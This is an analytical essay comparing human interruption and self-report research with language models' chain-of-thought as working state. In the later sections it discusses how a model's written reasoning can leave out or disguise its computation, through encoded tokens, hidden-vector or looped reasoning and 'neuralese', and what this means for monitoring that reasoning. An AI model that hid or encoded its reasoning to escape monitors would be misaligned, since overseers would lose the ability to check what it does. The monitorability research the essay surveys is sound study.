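### Notes compared with automatic records

The most direct test of notes in programming is a laboratory study in which DeLine and Parnin compared notes with two automatic records. One record was a tree of the files and methods the programmer had recently worked with, and the other was a timeline of the programmer's activity.

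The evidence for the records' advantage is based on small numbers. Programmers completed seven tasks with each record and four with notes, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance (p < 0.1). They also resumed sooner with the tree than with notes, after about 2.5 minutes compared with 4.5, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable either.

The problems people had with notes are more informative than the totals. DeLine and Parnin found that notes were good for restoring goals but poor for restoring context. One programmer remembered finding a certain piece of code but not where it was. A location like that is easy to write down, and a computer can record it automatically, so the automatic records may have worked better because they supplied facts that the programmers hadn't bothered to note.

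The records also had gaps. The tree was fast but incomplete, and people rated it below their notes, while they rated the timeline highest. A list of visited files can show that the programmer opened the currency code, but only her note, "Not currency", records that she ruled it out. Having both notes and records is probably best, though the comparison didn't test that.

Studies of other kinds of work suggest the missing context is more than a list of places. Rule and colleagues, who watched writers, programmers and graphic designers reconstruct their mental context, describe the process partly as *sensemaking*, which means forming an interpretation of the material instead of recalling a stored one. Two interpretations of the same draft can both be reasonable, so a writer could return to her outline, follow it faithfully and still end up arguing for something slightly different.

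### People who interrupt themselves

Notes probably work best for people who choose when to stop, since they can finish a thought first. Borst and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to switch between e-mail and a chat did so when they had no partial result to keep in mind. Stopping at the end of a subtask likewise leaves less to write down.

Field data suggest the opposite. Never Work in Theory's *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2021) summarises a study of 4,910 recorded tasks by 17 professional developers and a survey of 132. Most surveyed developers thought interruptions by others did more harm than those they chose themselves, but in the recorded tasks, developers who switched voluntarily did worse on the task they had left.

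The finding is a reason to be cautious about relying on what people believe about their own interruptions. It doesn't show that switching itself did the damage, because people often leave a task when they are tired or stuck, and a task on which someone is stuck would probably have gone badly anyway. Still, it doesn't support the hope that a programmer who can choose when to switch will resume without trouble.

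### Planning to come back

The best-known written aid in office work is the "ready-to-resume" plan. According to UW Bothell's *An ongoing study on the success of staying focused* (2024), an interrupted person writes down where she was in the project and what she had planned. University of Washington's *Task interrupted* (2018) describes the plan as taking about a minute, so it is close to what the programmer typed before her call.

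Sophie Leroy and Theresa Glomb developed the plan to solve a different problem. In *Tasks Interrupted*, they study how well people do the *interrupting* task. People who expect to be short of time when they return to their unfinished work tend to keep thinking about it, which Leroy calls attention residue. They switch less easily and do worse on the interrupting task than people who expect to have plenty of time.

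Writing a plan reduced this effect. People who made one retained more of the information in the interrupting task and made better decisions about it. But the International Coaching Federation's *Making a Plan When Changing Tasks May Improve Focus, Lower Distraction* notes that the studies measured only the interrupting task. The researchers expect a plan to help with the interrupted task too, and it may well, but they didn't test this.

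If a ready-to-resume plan works by letting people stop thinking about the old task, they will also rehearse it less, and rehearsal won't help them remember what they left out of the plan. The programmer might do better in her client meeting but remember less about the cache. That would fit the finding, cited by Parnin and Rugaber, that written notes are worse than mental ones for recalling details. Nobody seems to have checked whether the plan has this side effect.

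### How far the first premise holds

The first premise was that a person returning from an interruption has lost part of what was guiding her, even with her notes. This is probably not true of every interruption. If Borst is right, a person can keep a partial result in mind through an interruption that doesn't require her to hold another. For ordinary interruptions, which involve talking, reading or thinking about something else, there is good evidence for the loss itself. People lose their place, forget partial results, and need time to get them back.

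The evidence for "even with her notes" is much weaker. In Borst and colleagues' experiment, a note that held exactly the right fact appears to have made up for the loss completely. Notes that programmers wrote for themselves did less well, but that result rests on a difference of seven completed tasks to four.

Notes help a programmer recover her next step and open items, and a file list or a memory for place helps her recover locations. With these and the code, she can work out many of her partial results again. Her reasons are harder to recover, because a note like "Not currency" records only her conclusion. If she can't remember why she reached it, she must either trust the note or redo the work. The note also leaves out ideas she considered and dropped without comment, so she may work on one for an hour without knowing that she has already considered it.

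That last part is an inference from how notes work, not a finding. The experiments measured time, errors and completed tasks, which bear on the continuation test. None of them checked whether people with notes chose the next step they would have chosen without the interruption. Researchers could ask programmers just before an interruption which file they plan to open next, then see whether they open it. But the question would make the programmers rehearse the answer, and their reply would serve as a note.

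The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. People often lose part of what was guiding them, at least for a while, and the notes they write restore only some of it. Measurements of resumption can't show how much of the rest they could have written down, given more time and a reason to do so.

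## What people cannot report about their own decisions

Suppose the client call starts an hour late, and the programmer spends the hour on her notes. She writes down why she ruled out the currency code, which functions she has read and how sure she is about the discount. According to the second premise of the argument, the notes would still leave out something that was guiding her, because she had no access to it.

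Things go missing from notes for at least three reasons, and only the third supports the premise. The programmer may not have thought something worth writing down, such as the single-currency order that let her rule out the conversion. She may know something but find it hard to put into words, such as how she tells careless code from careful code at a glance. Or she may not know that something influenced her, such as an out-of-date price that she never consciously noticed. With the extra hour, she could record the single-currency order and might write a clumsy paragraph about careless code, but she still could not report the influence of the price.

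### Knowledge that is hard to write down

*Tacit knowledge* usually means knowledge that a person has but can't state. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote that he knew how to ride a bicycle and swim but couldn't explain how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he wrote more generally that "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi explained this by how attention works. To attend to one thing, a person relies on her awareness of many others, and she can reliably report only what she is attending to. If she turns her full attention to one of the details she was relying on, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole. A programmer who feels that a function looks wrong can check it line by line and may well find a fault. But this is different from what she did at first glance, and the fault she finds may not be the one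 that bothered her.

The best-known field study of tacit knowledge, Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), followed laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser first built in Quebec. Collins reported in *Changing Order* (1985) that no scientist copied the laser from published or other written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact, and nobody succeeded whose only contact was a middleman.

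In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that the laser needed a big, heavy capacitor, which people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long, so it had too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current), and the laser didn't work. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one too.

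One more sentence in the published articles, telling readers to keep that wire short, would have fixed this particular problem. Their authors left it out, perhaps because they didn't realise that readers would need it. Collins uses "tacit" both for knowledge that nobody has written down and for knowledge that nobody could, so his study supports the second premise less strongly than it first appears to. Writing would probably help less with what Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, call somatic tacit knowledge, the bodily skill a scientist needs to build and handle equipment.

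Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, made a similar argument about software. He held that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem at hand, and that the code and its documents are secondary. In his view, a program decays when people without a proper grasp of the theory modify it.

Naur described a group that took over a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and planned to extend it. The group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and access to the original programmers. Even so, several of its proposed changes added patches instead of using what the compiler's structure already offered. The original programmers noticed immediately and suggested simple changes that fitted the design.

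More documentation might not have helped, since the documents already discussed the structure that the new group overlooked. But this is a single case, and it concerns what other people can learn from a document. The original programmers had good access to their theory. Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory includes being able to explain things, justify them and answer questions about them. The programmers couldn't, however, write down in advance the answer to every question someone might later ask.

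A phone call also doesn't erase skills and theories of this kind. After forty minutes the programmer still knows how to read code, so her notes don't have to supply that knowledge unless someone else takes over the work. The second premise holds only if something guided her that she couldn't have reported and that the call could have made her lose.

### Causes that people don't know about

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when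 asked about it directly.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which Nisbett and Wilson expected to make them think of Tide. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. About a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them once Nisbett and Wilson suggested it, but these reports didn't match the actual effects. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of people who reported one was more than double the number the pairs had probably influenced.

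Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment from 1931, in which Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third said that the hint had helped. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them gave the credit to that one. (Researchers now plant hints in questions for language models and check whether the written reasoning mentions them.)

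Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual causes. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a long job application and rate the applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee during her interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then said how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Other people, who hadn't read the application, guessed how such details would influence someone.

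For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects of the details, where 1 is a perfect match, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked the applicant, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. The two groups' answers agreed closely on every rating, whether or not the answers were correct. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation is not evidence of self-knowledge if an outsider could have given it too.

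Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. They also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the response. They accepted that people might do better if someone interrupted them in the middle of a decision and told them to attend to their own thinking, but considered this too artificial to matter in daily life. A programmer who writes notes when a colleague interrupts is in nearly that position.

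### Explaining a choice one didn't make

The detergent study shows that the word pairs changed some students' answers, but not which students were affected. A student who said she named Tide because her mother used it may have been right about her reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individual people giving a reason that couldn't be true, which they described in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*.

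Researchers showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph.

Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of the 354 trials that had one (13%). Including participants who later said they had noticed something brought the total to at most 26%. They did somewhat better when they could look for as long as they liked, but no better when the two faces were very different. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*. According to Johansson, as reported in *The Psychologist*, interviews afterwards ruled out that participants had noticed but been afraid to say so. Hall (2010) obtained similar results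 with tastes and smells. People detected no more than half of the swaps, even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Three raters judged the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a swap, and found no difference between the swapped and unswapped cases. Some participants praised a feature that only the wrong face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Others mentioned a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a woman who wasn't smiling, so they evidently remembered something about their choice.

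*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's research. Choice blindness shows that a person can make up a reason on the spot, with ordinary confidence, and take it for the original one. The same could happen to a programmer who reads "Discount applied twice?" and has to work out again why she thought so. The finding doesn't show that people are unaware of their reasons while they are choosing, because the participants explained themselves afterwards, with the wrong face in front of them, and some may have taken the question to mean "what do you like about her?"

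### What people can report by thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, defended verbal reports by asking what a person has in mind when she makes one. In their model, whatever she is attending to is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time. She can report it while it is there, but later she can report only the parts she stored in long-term memory and can retrieve.

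How much a report disturbs a person's thinking depends on what she has to do to produce it. If she only says aloud words that are already in her mind (Level 1), her thinking shouldn't change or slow down. If she has to translate an image into words (Level 2), she may take longer but will go through the same steps. If she has to explain herself, or report things she wouldn't otherwise have attended to (Level 3), the extra thinking may change what she does.

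Experiments mostly support this. In one that Ericsson and Simon describe, 40 people thought aloud while they worked out which feature distinguished the correct letter in a series of pairs, and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved equally many problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer. In another, people stated a rule before they sorted each card, and in all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would.

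Giving reasons, by contrast, can change how people perform. Gagné and Smith asked some of their participants to state a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi. Those participants needed fewer moves than the others and later did better on a harder version. A programmer who spends an hour writing down her reasons may therefore think more carefully and change her mind about the discount. That could be good for the shop, but her notes would then lead to a different decision from the one she would have made without stopping to write.

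Ericsson and Simon agree that much thinking never becomes reportable. People recognise a face or retrieve a familiar name without any intermediate step they could describe. Nisbett and Wilson point out that when someone asks for your mother's maiden name, the answer simply appears. With practice, steps that a beginner could report become automatic and can no longer be reported. People also tend to fall silent when a problem becomes very demanding, so a record of their thinking is likely to be least complete at the hardest point.

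One of the experiments they review comes close to testing whether people working from notes make the same decisions as before. People learned to sort items by whether they fitted a concept, and wrote down the rule they were using. A week later they sorted the items again from their own written rules, and strangers sorted them from the same rules. The writers' second attempts agreed more closely with the strangers' sorting than with their own first attempts. The writers had apparently used something in their first attempts that they didn't write down and no longer had a week later.

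The loss was small, since all the sortings agreed fairly well. It was greatest for rules that people wrote in the middle of learning, when their ideas were most complicated, and almost absent for rules written at the beginning or after they had mastered the task. This is discouraging for the programmer, who is in the middle of her bug. But the rules averaged only about eight words, and Ericsson and Simon suspect that the instructions didn't bring out everything people knew. They also suggest that seeing the items reminded people of earlier examples as they sorted. Longer notes might have closed some of the gap.

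### What the critics of unconscious influence found

Ericsson and Simon thought that Nisbett and Wilson had often asked questions that people couldn't answer from memory. In one study, an interviewer told participants that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked why. The participants couldn't remember the cause of a difference between themselves and strangers, so they had to guess. Ericsson and Simon also noticed that, in Maier's results, people who said the pendulum idea came to them in a single step didn't mention the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did.

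Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argued that a test of awareness should be reliable, so that a wish to look sensible doesn't distort the answers. It should ask about information relevant to the decision, ask as soon as possible afterward, and give people the same cues they had when they decided. By these standards, they found little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in the decision research they reviewed.

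Newell and Shanks's main example is Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study. Shoppers usually looked at the pairs from left to right. Suppose they preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. Since the pairs were identical, they would end up with the one on the far right, and they would be correct to say that they had chosen by quality. Position would only have determined the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person. Nisbett and Wilson didn't ask whether shoppers had compared the pairs one after another, which they would have needed to do to show an unconscious influence.

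This is a good objection to the stocking study, but it doesn't apply to the word pairs, which changed people's answers without any such comparison. Newell and Shanks also cite later experiments in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers could, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson's claim. Those results make it hard to maintain that self-reports are only educated guesses.

Research on experts suggests that people know more about their own judgments than they can put into numbers. In one study, 13 stockbrokers rated how much weight they gave to each piece of information about a stock, and their ratings correlated only 0.34 with the weights that a statistical analysis of their decisions found. In another, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts, one showing the weights in their own decisions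 and the rest those of colleagues, and picked the three that seemed most like their own. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Recognising a chart is easier than drawing one, and writing a note is more like drawing. However, people's ratings of how much they had relied on each cue corresponded well to what they had done when they gave the ratings immediately after every prediction. Giving a single rating after hundreds of decisions is a much harder test. The dispute still continues. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) replied to the review in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, and Newell and Shanks answered their critics in *The primacy of conscious decision making* (2014).

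### What a careful note-writer can record

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, how they evaluate things and what intermediate results they have reached, and Ericsson and Simon expect people to be able to report these things. The programmer can therefore write down the four or five guesses she is still considering, her confidence in each, what she has ruled out and on what evidence, and which file she means to open next. She has to do this while she still has them in mind. She can also write that the cache bothers her.

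She can record only part of her know-how, perhaps by pointing to code that looks right. She can't record how she recognised a familiar pattern, what brought the cache to mind, or the effect of a price that she never noticed. If she tries to explain the hunch, she may write down a plausible reason that played no part in it, and neither she nor a colleague could detect the mistake from the page.

The second premise is therefore true, but it is narrower than Nisbett and Wilson's title suggests. Nobody in this debate thinks people can report every step of recognition and recall, and those steps help determine what a person thinks of next. It is less certain how often ordinary decisions also depend on influences people would deny, and no experiment has measured how much of the mental state behind a decision people cannot report. Many gaps in real notes probably have more ordinary causes, such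 as haste.

A note like "cache next" would still give the programmer her next step, but it would be less useful for later decisions. If an out-of-date price had prompted her hunch and she had kept working, a second out-of-date price might have strengthened it. If she returned with only the note, she could overlook that second price.

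## The full transcript as a language model's working state

When the programmer returns, she has her notes, the code and whatever she still remembers. A language model about to write its next token has only the text so far. According to the third premise of the argument, the model's written reasoning relates to its computation as her notes relate to her thought. Levy and colleagues instead regard reasoning text as *state* in the computing sense, meaning whatever a process needs to continue, and text can provide this without describing the process.

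### A whiteboard and no memory

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a room who must solve a problem written on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, her memory resets to what it was when she walked in. Between resets she can read the board and add one word. She would probably write down intermediate results, but she might do several sums in her head before writing one of them, so the board wouldn't show every calculation. She might also use abbreviations that only she understands and that a visitor could easily misread.

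The person corresponds to the model, ten seconds to one pass of computation, and each word to a token. Levy and colleagues write the process as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(k) is the text after k new tokens, M is the model, and ⊕ means "add to the end". S(0) is the user's question. M is the same on every pass, and the text is its only input.

A single pass can do only as much work as the network's layers allow. A model that writes down a result can build on it in later passes, which lets it solve problems that take too many steps for one pass.

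### Forty-two and how to get there

Levy and colleagues then replace the model with a much simpler function, one that computes the Catalan numbers. These turn up in many counting problems, and the first six are 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42. To get the next number, the function multiplies the first number so far by the last, the second by the second-last, and so on, and adds up the results. From 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 it computes

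1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

and adds 42 to the list. The list is all it needs to continue. Someone could stop it after 14, leave the list in a drawer for a year, and still get 42. But few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of 42, because the multiplications and additions aren't in it.

The list doesn't even determine which method produced it. Under another rule for the same sequence, the kth number is the previous one times (4k − 6)/k, so the sixth is 14 × 18/6, which is also 42. Both methods produce the same list, so nobody could tell them apart by reading it. But if someone changes the 2 to a 3, the first method gives 47 as the sixth number, while the second still gives 42 because it uses only the last number and its position.

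Levy and colleagues add two variations. In one, the function computes two numbers at a time and writes down only the second, so it finishes in three rounds instead of six. (They give the intermediate values as 1, 2 and 5, but writing every second number gives 1, 5 and then 42.) The function loses nothing by leaving out the skipped numbers, because it works them out again each time, but a reader would be wrong to take the list for a full set of steps.

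In the other, the function adds ten to every number it writes, so the list reads 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It subtracts ten from each number before using the list in the next step, and at the end it subtracts ten from 52 and returns 42. This version works as well as the original, but the written numbers no longer mean what they appear to. Levy and colleagues suggest that when a model writes "I need to reconsider this approach", the sentence might similarly serve some purpose other than expressing second thoughts.

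These examples show only what is possible and aren't evidence that models write in code. Levy and colleagues note that models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary language, which may lead them to use words in their ordinary senses even when the words serve as working state. The skipping version seems closer to what models do. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that leading models already do useful computation while processing meaningless tokens.

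The Catalan list passes the continuation test and the same-decision test but fails the explanation test. Levy and colleagues doubt that one text can easily both carry the results forward and describe how the model reached them. The best wording for one purpose may be poor for the other.

### What a pause does to a model

Suppose the software stops a model halfway through its reasoning, saves only the transcript and resumes the next day. The hidden state and the KV cache, which may have held partial results that the model never wrote down, are gone. One might expect the model to have lost those results, as the programmer lost her sense of why the cache bothered her.

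A standard language model can lose its cache of keys and values without losing information, provided that the same model gets the complete transcript. The keys and values for a token depend only on that token, the tokens before it and the trained weights, so later text can't change them. Given the same tokens and weights, the model computes the same keys and values again, apart from small rounding differences, though this takes computing time. If part of the transcript is missing, the model may not recover the same keys and values for later text, because those also depended on the missing part.

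The hidden state is still part of the state behind the decision, as defined here. If an engineer changed its numbers directly, the next token might change too. But an ordinary pause can't change those numbers if the transcript stays the same.

An interrupted person differs from the model in three ways. Her goals fade, whereas a sentence in a transcript has the same effect after a year as after a second. (The model doesn't benefit from the break either, so it never comes back with a better idea.)

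The programmer also keeps only some of her thoughts, many of them in outline, while a transcript keeps every word the model wrote, including guesses that led nowhere. Where she has only "Not currency", the model may have written three paragraphs on why the currency code was not at fault, and the transcript still contains all three.

Finally, the experiment on written sorting rules suggested that she no longer reads her notes quite as she did when she wrote them. A model's weights don't change during a pause, so it processes its old text exactly as it did before, and even a private code like the added tens would still work.

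The third premise is therefore only half right. Like a person's notes, a transcript leaves out most of the work that produced it. But unlike the programmer's notes, a complete transcript includes everything needed to go on as before. The evidence about what people lose when interrupted therefore can't show that a model loses anything when the software pauses it and reloads all its text. If the model's chain-of-thought is an incomplete record, that is because it omits work done within each pass, which would be missing even without an interruption.

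### Chance and different readers

A model that resumes from a perfect transcript has lost nothing, but it may still open a different file than it would have without the pause, because its tokens are picked partly at random. Levy and colleagues account for this randomness by treating the random seed, the number that determines the software's random picks, as part of the input.

Changing the reader is more serious. Suppose an ordinary Catalan function receives the list 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 from the version that adds ten. It takes the numbers at face value and computes

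11×24 + 11×15 + 12×12 + 15×11 + 24×11 = 1002

instead of 42. A company that hands a long job from one model to another, or updates a model halfway through, runs a milder form of this risk. The new model can read the English, but it computes its own hidden results from it, and nothing guarantees that they match those of the model that wrote it.

### Models that pass on more than text

Some designs do part of the reasoning in hidden states instead of words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two of them, COCONUT and CODI. After reading the question, such a model feeds the hidden state at the last position back in as the next input instead of picking a token, sometimes adjusting it first with a small learned function. It repeats this a set number of times and then writes its answer in words. Researchers train COCONUT by gradually replacing pieces of a written chain-of-thought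 with these hidden steps. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes such methods as trading a readable chain for efficiency.

A saved file containing only the words would not hold the working state of a model like this. The software would have to save the hidden vectors too, or make the model repeat the hidden steps. If those steps involve no randomness, repeating them from the same text gives the same vectors, so the state can still be recovered in principle. But the model would have to redo its reasoning, and a person reading the file would find nothing between the question and the answer.

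A *looped* model sends its hidden state through the same layers several times before it produces each token (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*). Ouro-2.6B-Thinking has 48 layers and by default runs through them four times, which gives it the depth of a 192-layer network. The loops end before the model picks a token, and it starts the next token from the text again, so a complete transcript is still enough for the same model to continue from. The extra loops only allow more unwritten computation per token, which matters for the explanation test.

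This distinction became important in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique makes OpenAI's Astra model reveal less of its thinking. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reported that an anonymous source had identified the technique as "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Researchers use *neuralese* to mean reasoning in a form that people can't reliably read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023, but he didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. If he is right about the depth, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems.

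In October, Wang and colleagues still described the use of looping in GPT-6 Astra as speculation, and they found few openly available looped models, most of them small. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calls it an open question whether leading models will move to reasoning in hidden vectors, but notes that developers have an incentive to make the change because writing a token discards much of what the network has computed. For now, Levy and colleagues' account fits models that reason in text, including looped ones, but a developer could build a leading model that it doesn't fit.

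### Stopping a model in mid-thought

If a complete transcript preserves the working state, a model stopped partway should be able to use what it has already written. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this on mathematics and programming problems. They let each model reason to the end, then cut the reasoning at set points from 10% to 90% of its length and made the model answer from all the text before the cut.

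In most cases, accuracy rose steadily as Wu and colleagues let models write more of their reasoning before cutting it off. The exceptions were small. For one model, Magistral, stopping late gave slightly better results on some hard problems than letting it finish. After early cuts, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which made some answers to hard problems up to ten times longer than usual. On programming tasks, where the answer had to be code, they continued their reasoning in the comments.

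Asking a model to hurry did more damage on hard problems. Wu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible, and accuracy fell by up to 30%, mainly because some models stopped reasoning almost immediately. In one example, a model had to find the probability that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that she had won some prize. Before the interruption, it had correctly counted 115 winning draws in its transcript, only one of which wins the grand prize. In its hurried answer, it repeated the 115 and set up the right division, but gave the result as 1/105 instead of 1/115.

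Accuracy fell most when the interruption brought new information. Wu and colleagues altered the details of a problem, let the model start on the altered version, and then sent a correction that restored the original. In one altered problem, 48 students take turns in an escape room in groups of six, each group for 45 minutes, which takes 360 minutes. The correction changes this to 40 students in groups of eight, so the right answer becomes 225 minutes. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when such corrections arrived late in the reasoning.

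These losses look like a programmer's trouble after a phone call, but the cause is different. The software removed nothing. It left the question and all the reasoning in place and added a correction. Wu and colleagues attribute about 80% of the errors after an update to what they call self-doubt, in which the model questions whether the correction is right and goes on with the old problem. (That figure comes from updates 30% of the way through, and they used another language model to classify the errors.)

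They then added a few words after the correction, written as if by the model, saying that the update came from the user and that the reasoning should now take it into account. On the two easier sets of mathematics problems, this completely removed the loss. The added words contained no partial results from the earlier work, so they couldn't have replaced anything the model had lost, and only changed how it used the text it had.

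On competition mathematics and on programming, the added words helped less, and some of the loss remained. The models still had everything they had written, so the most likely explanation is that they had trouble revising a long stretch of reasoning about the wrong problem. Interrupted people tend to have the opposite problem of losing track of their old plan. The experiment used only models with public weights, because companies that sell access to their models generally don't let outsiders interrupt the reasoning. It also tested only single questions, so it doesn't show how an agent with tools would handle interruptions.

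A silent pause also differs from these interruptions because stopping the software and reloading the transcript adds no tokens. "Please hurry" and "the problem has changed" are new text, which by the update rule can change everything after it.

### A secret word that nobody wrote down

Most of these tests kept the model's reasoning in the transcript, but many chat programs delete it after each reply to save space. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) studied how this deletion affects a game in which the model thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. In one game they tried in November 2025, Gemini 3 chose GALAXY in its reasoning and showed six blanks. The software then deleted the reasoning. When the player asked whether the word had an A, the model, now working from JUNGLE, said no.

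To measure the problem, Baldelli and colleagues let each game run for four turns and then copied it several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the one revealed or another that fit the letters so far. A model passed if it said yes to the word it had revealed and no to all the others. They ran 50 games for each of four models.

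Without their earlier reasoning, the models passed in 2% to 12% of games, and when the software kept it, they passed in 82% to 98%. Several memory systems that store facts from the visible conversation didn't help, since the secret had never appeared there. Short private notes did help. In the best version, the software had the model rewrite a small memory after every turn, and the models passed in 76% to 100% of games, usually using fewer than 100 tokens of notes. For this task, one line naming the word works as well as the whole chain-of-thought, much as a correct mark above the column did for Borst's students.

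Keeping the reasoning wasn't always enough. In a second game, models played a patient with a secret illness, and one model passed only 16% of the time even with its reasoning kept. It often failed by naming the illness in the conversation.

### Does the Hangman theorem hold?

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model can play properly from the visible conversation alone. They require that at least two words remain possible until the rules of the game settle the word (*public underdetermination*), and that every reply be correct for one fixed word (*hidden-state consistency*).

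To prove this, suppose that GALAXY and JUNGLE both fit the board and the player asks about the letter A. The right answer is yes if the secret is GALAXY and no if it is JUNGLE. But the model's input is the same conversation in both cases, so it must give the same answer or, if it answers at random, the same odds of each answer. Either way, it can't be reliably right in both cases.

The argument doesn't cover a model that works out the secret word again each turn. Suppose a program picks JUNGLE if the player's opening message has an odd number of letters, and GALAXY otherwise. The player writes "Let's play Hangman", which has 15 letters. The program shows six blanks, which fit both words. When the player asks about an A, the program recounts the letters in the opening message and says no. It has stored nothing, yet all its replies fit one fixed word, and the player couldn't have told which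 word it was before asking about the A. With a whole dictionary and a more complicated rule, the program could play a full game.

The proof doesn't rule this out because it assumes that the same conversation could have occurred with either secret. For this program, the opening message determines the word, so no game that starts with "Let's play Hangman" has GALAXY as its secret. The program's replies all fit one fixed word, which is all the definition of consistency requires. The proof shows that a model can't be consistent for every word it might have held, which is a different claim.

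The program's word counts as secret under Baldelli and colleagues' definition, even though anyone who knew the rule could work it out from the opening message. They define "possible" by the rules of the game, and in their experiment they check only whether other words fit the board and whether the secret has appeared in the chat. The theorem would stand if "possible" meant possible for someone who knows exactly how the program works. It does hold for secrets that can differ while the visible conversation stays the same, such as a word drawn at random or given to the model privately. A model needs some private record to keep a secret like that.

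Baldelli and colleagues nearly make this point in an appendix, where they note that a model that always picks its most likely token would arrive at a single secret from a fixed prompt. This exception to the theorem didn't help the models they tested. GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word, which suggests that it partly recomputed the same choice. But it passed only 12% of its games when its reasoning wasn't stored, often because it also said yes to other words that fitted. The theorem is too strong as stated, but the experimental finding doesn't depend on it.

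### Reports of a choice that came later

A model that reveals "planet" at the end of a Hangman game may not have chosen the word at the start. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report or explanation of a choice as evidence that the choice or the reason already existed.

His argument follows from the update rule. Suppose someone tells a model to choose secretly among ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run then has the same transcript and so leaves the model in the same state. If it later answers 7 in one run and 3 in another, the difference must have arisen after "DONE", when the software picked the answer's tokens. The question also added new text to the transcript, so even a model that always gave the same answer might have settled on it only when asked.

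Shkolnikov tried this with two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and their answers were spread across the ten options. When he added text telling the models that their secret choice was number 8, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. When he had the software pick an option at random and wrote the result into the transcript, the models stuck to it about 99% of the time.

This affects how to interpret experiments in which a model's "secret" seems to drift. A model asked for its secret number at several points in a game might say 3, then 7, then 1. Some researchers have taken such answers as signs of a belief that changes over time. Shkolnikov found similar drift when no number had been chosen, and almost none when the text contained the chosen number.

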